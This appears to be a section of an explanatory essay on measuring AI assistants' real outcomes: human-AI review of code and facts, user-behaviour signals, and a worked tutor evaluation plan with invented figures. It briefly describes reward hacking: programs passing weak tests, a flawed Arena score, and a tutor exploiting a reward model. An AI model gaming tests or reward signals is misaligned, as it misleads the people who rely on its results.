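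When contractors started from CriticGPT's draft review, they wrote more thorough reviews than they did alone. They caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT did by itself, but reported fewer imaginary ones. They often deleted its comments and less often added their own, so they probably helped mainly by removing false alarms. CriticGPT also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that annotators had rated as flawless, so training on those ratings would have rewarded the errors.

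In 2024, people with the critic did not clearly beat the critic alone at finding bugs. Jain and colleagues improved on their AI alone by giving people only the cases where people had an advantage. Their AI fact-checker searched the web and judged each of 1,918 sentences up to 50 times. They used the share of matching verdicts as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was lowest, the AI was right 60.5 percent of the time, compared with 71.3 percent for the majority verdict of human raters.

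| Who judged the sentences | Share judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Individual people | 75.1% |
| Majority of several people | 80.6% |
| AI | 87.7% |
| AI, with people judging the 280 doubtful cases | 89.3% |
| The same, with people shown evidence the AI found | 91.3% |

Jain and colleagues chose the cutoff for doubtful cases partly because it gave high accuracy on these same sentences, so the gain might be slightly smaller on new ones.

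The kind of help made a large difference. Raters relied on the AI too much when they saw its verdict, explanation and confidence. When they saw only its search results and quotations, they did better if the AI was right and no worse if it was wrong. But as they gained practice, this evidence stopped helping, and seeing the AI's conclusions made them less accurate. A company that adopts such a system therefore has to keep checking that it works.

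This kind of help can remove errors that a rater could recognize with the right information. It doesn't measure whether the person who asked the question later learned anything or saved time. It also requires an AI system whose judgments someone has checked against known answers. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that AI judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of quality, so replacing human raters with an unchecked AI judge could just swap one set of preferences for another.

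### Measuring what happened

Other evidence doesn't depend on opinion, but each kind measures only part of the result. A test can show that a program fails on a particular input, and an exam without AI can show what a student learned. A log can show how long a task took, but not how long it would have taken without AI. Bad programs can also pass if the tests are too few and too easy, as in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

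Records of user behavior need as much scrutiny as ratings. In June 2026, Arena began ranking agents partly on signals such as whether users download the files an agent makes, express disapproval or ask it to try again. One score originally measured whether an agent fixed a mistake right after the user corrected the agent. This gave agents that made many mistakes more chances to score well than agents that made few, and an agent that got everything right the first time earned no credit. In September, Arena changed the score to cover every turn it could judge. Downloads can mislead too, because users may download a report before they notice that its figures are wrong.

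### A worked evaluation plan

A company can find out how wrong its ratings are without measuring the outcome of every session. Suppose it wants to choose between two versions of a mathematics tutor. It recruits students who say they want to learn the material, randomly assigns each to version A or version B, and collects ratings from 20,000 students on each version. After the session, it asks each student, "Could you now solve a similar problem without help?" It asks separately how much they liked the session, so that they don't use the first answer to express enjoyment.

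Before seeing any answers, the company also picks 1,600 students per version at random. A week later, each of these students tries a similar problem without AI. The numbers below are invented.

| | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| All students who answered yes | 76% | 86% |
| Tested students who had answered yes | 1,200 | 1,360 |
| Of these, solved the problem | 840 (70%) | 816 (60%) |
| Tested students who had answered no | 400 | 240 |
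| Of these, solved the problem | 120 (30%) | 60 (25%) |
| Estimated success among all students | 60.4% | 55.1% |

To get the last row, the company applies the tested students' success rates to all students who gave the same answer. For version A, this gives 0.76 × 0.70 + 0.24 × 0.30 = 0.604. Students overestimated their success by about 16 percentage points with version A and 31 with version B. A company that relied on their answers would release version B, although students learned more from version A.

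The estimated difference in success is 5.3 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 2 to 9. With only 400 students per version, the interval would have run from about −1 to 12, and the company could not have been confident that A was better.

The estimates rely mostly on the tests. Students' ratings predict their success only weakly, so all 40,000 ratings improve the estimates about as much as testing another 100 to 200 students per version would. Ratings would add more if students could better tell whether they had learned the material.

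The company also can't reuse the correction for a new version, so each version needs its own sample. If it had tested only version A, found that students overestimated by 16 points, and subtracted 16 from version B's 86 percent, it would have estimated B's success at 70 percent and released the worse tutor. Training on ratings can make this error larger because it favors whatever raises the ratings.

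Missing results can undo the benefit of choosing students at random. If 10 percent of those picked for version A skip the test and 60.4 percent of the rest succeed, the true rate could be from 54 to 64 percent. That range is wider than the difference between the versions, so it would be worth paying students to take the test. Students who don't answer the question after the session can form a third group with its own success rate. The company should also test some students who studied without AI, because comparing the two versions won't show whether either one helps.

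For a coding assistant, the company could sample finished tasks and check them with tests that neither the developer nor the assistant has seen. A month later, it could check whether the team had to repair or undo the work, and count the hours colleagues spent reviewing it. To estimate time saved, it would also have to randomly choose which tasks developers may use AI on. It should draw the tasks from an existing list, because developers in METR's later experiment held back work they didn't want to do without AI.

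This plan corrects the average for each version, so it can help the company choose which version to release. It can't correct individual ratings for use in training, because it doesn't show which of the untested students misjudged themselves. The company could train a reward model to predict test results from the sessions it followed up. But that model would have weaknesses, and a tutor trained on its scores could learn to exploit them, so the company would still need to test a fresh sample of students and keep their results out of training.
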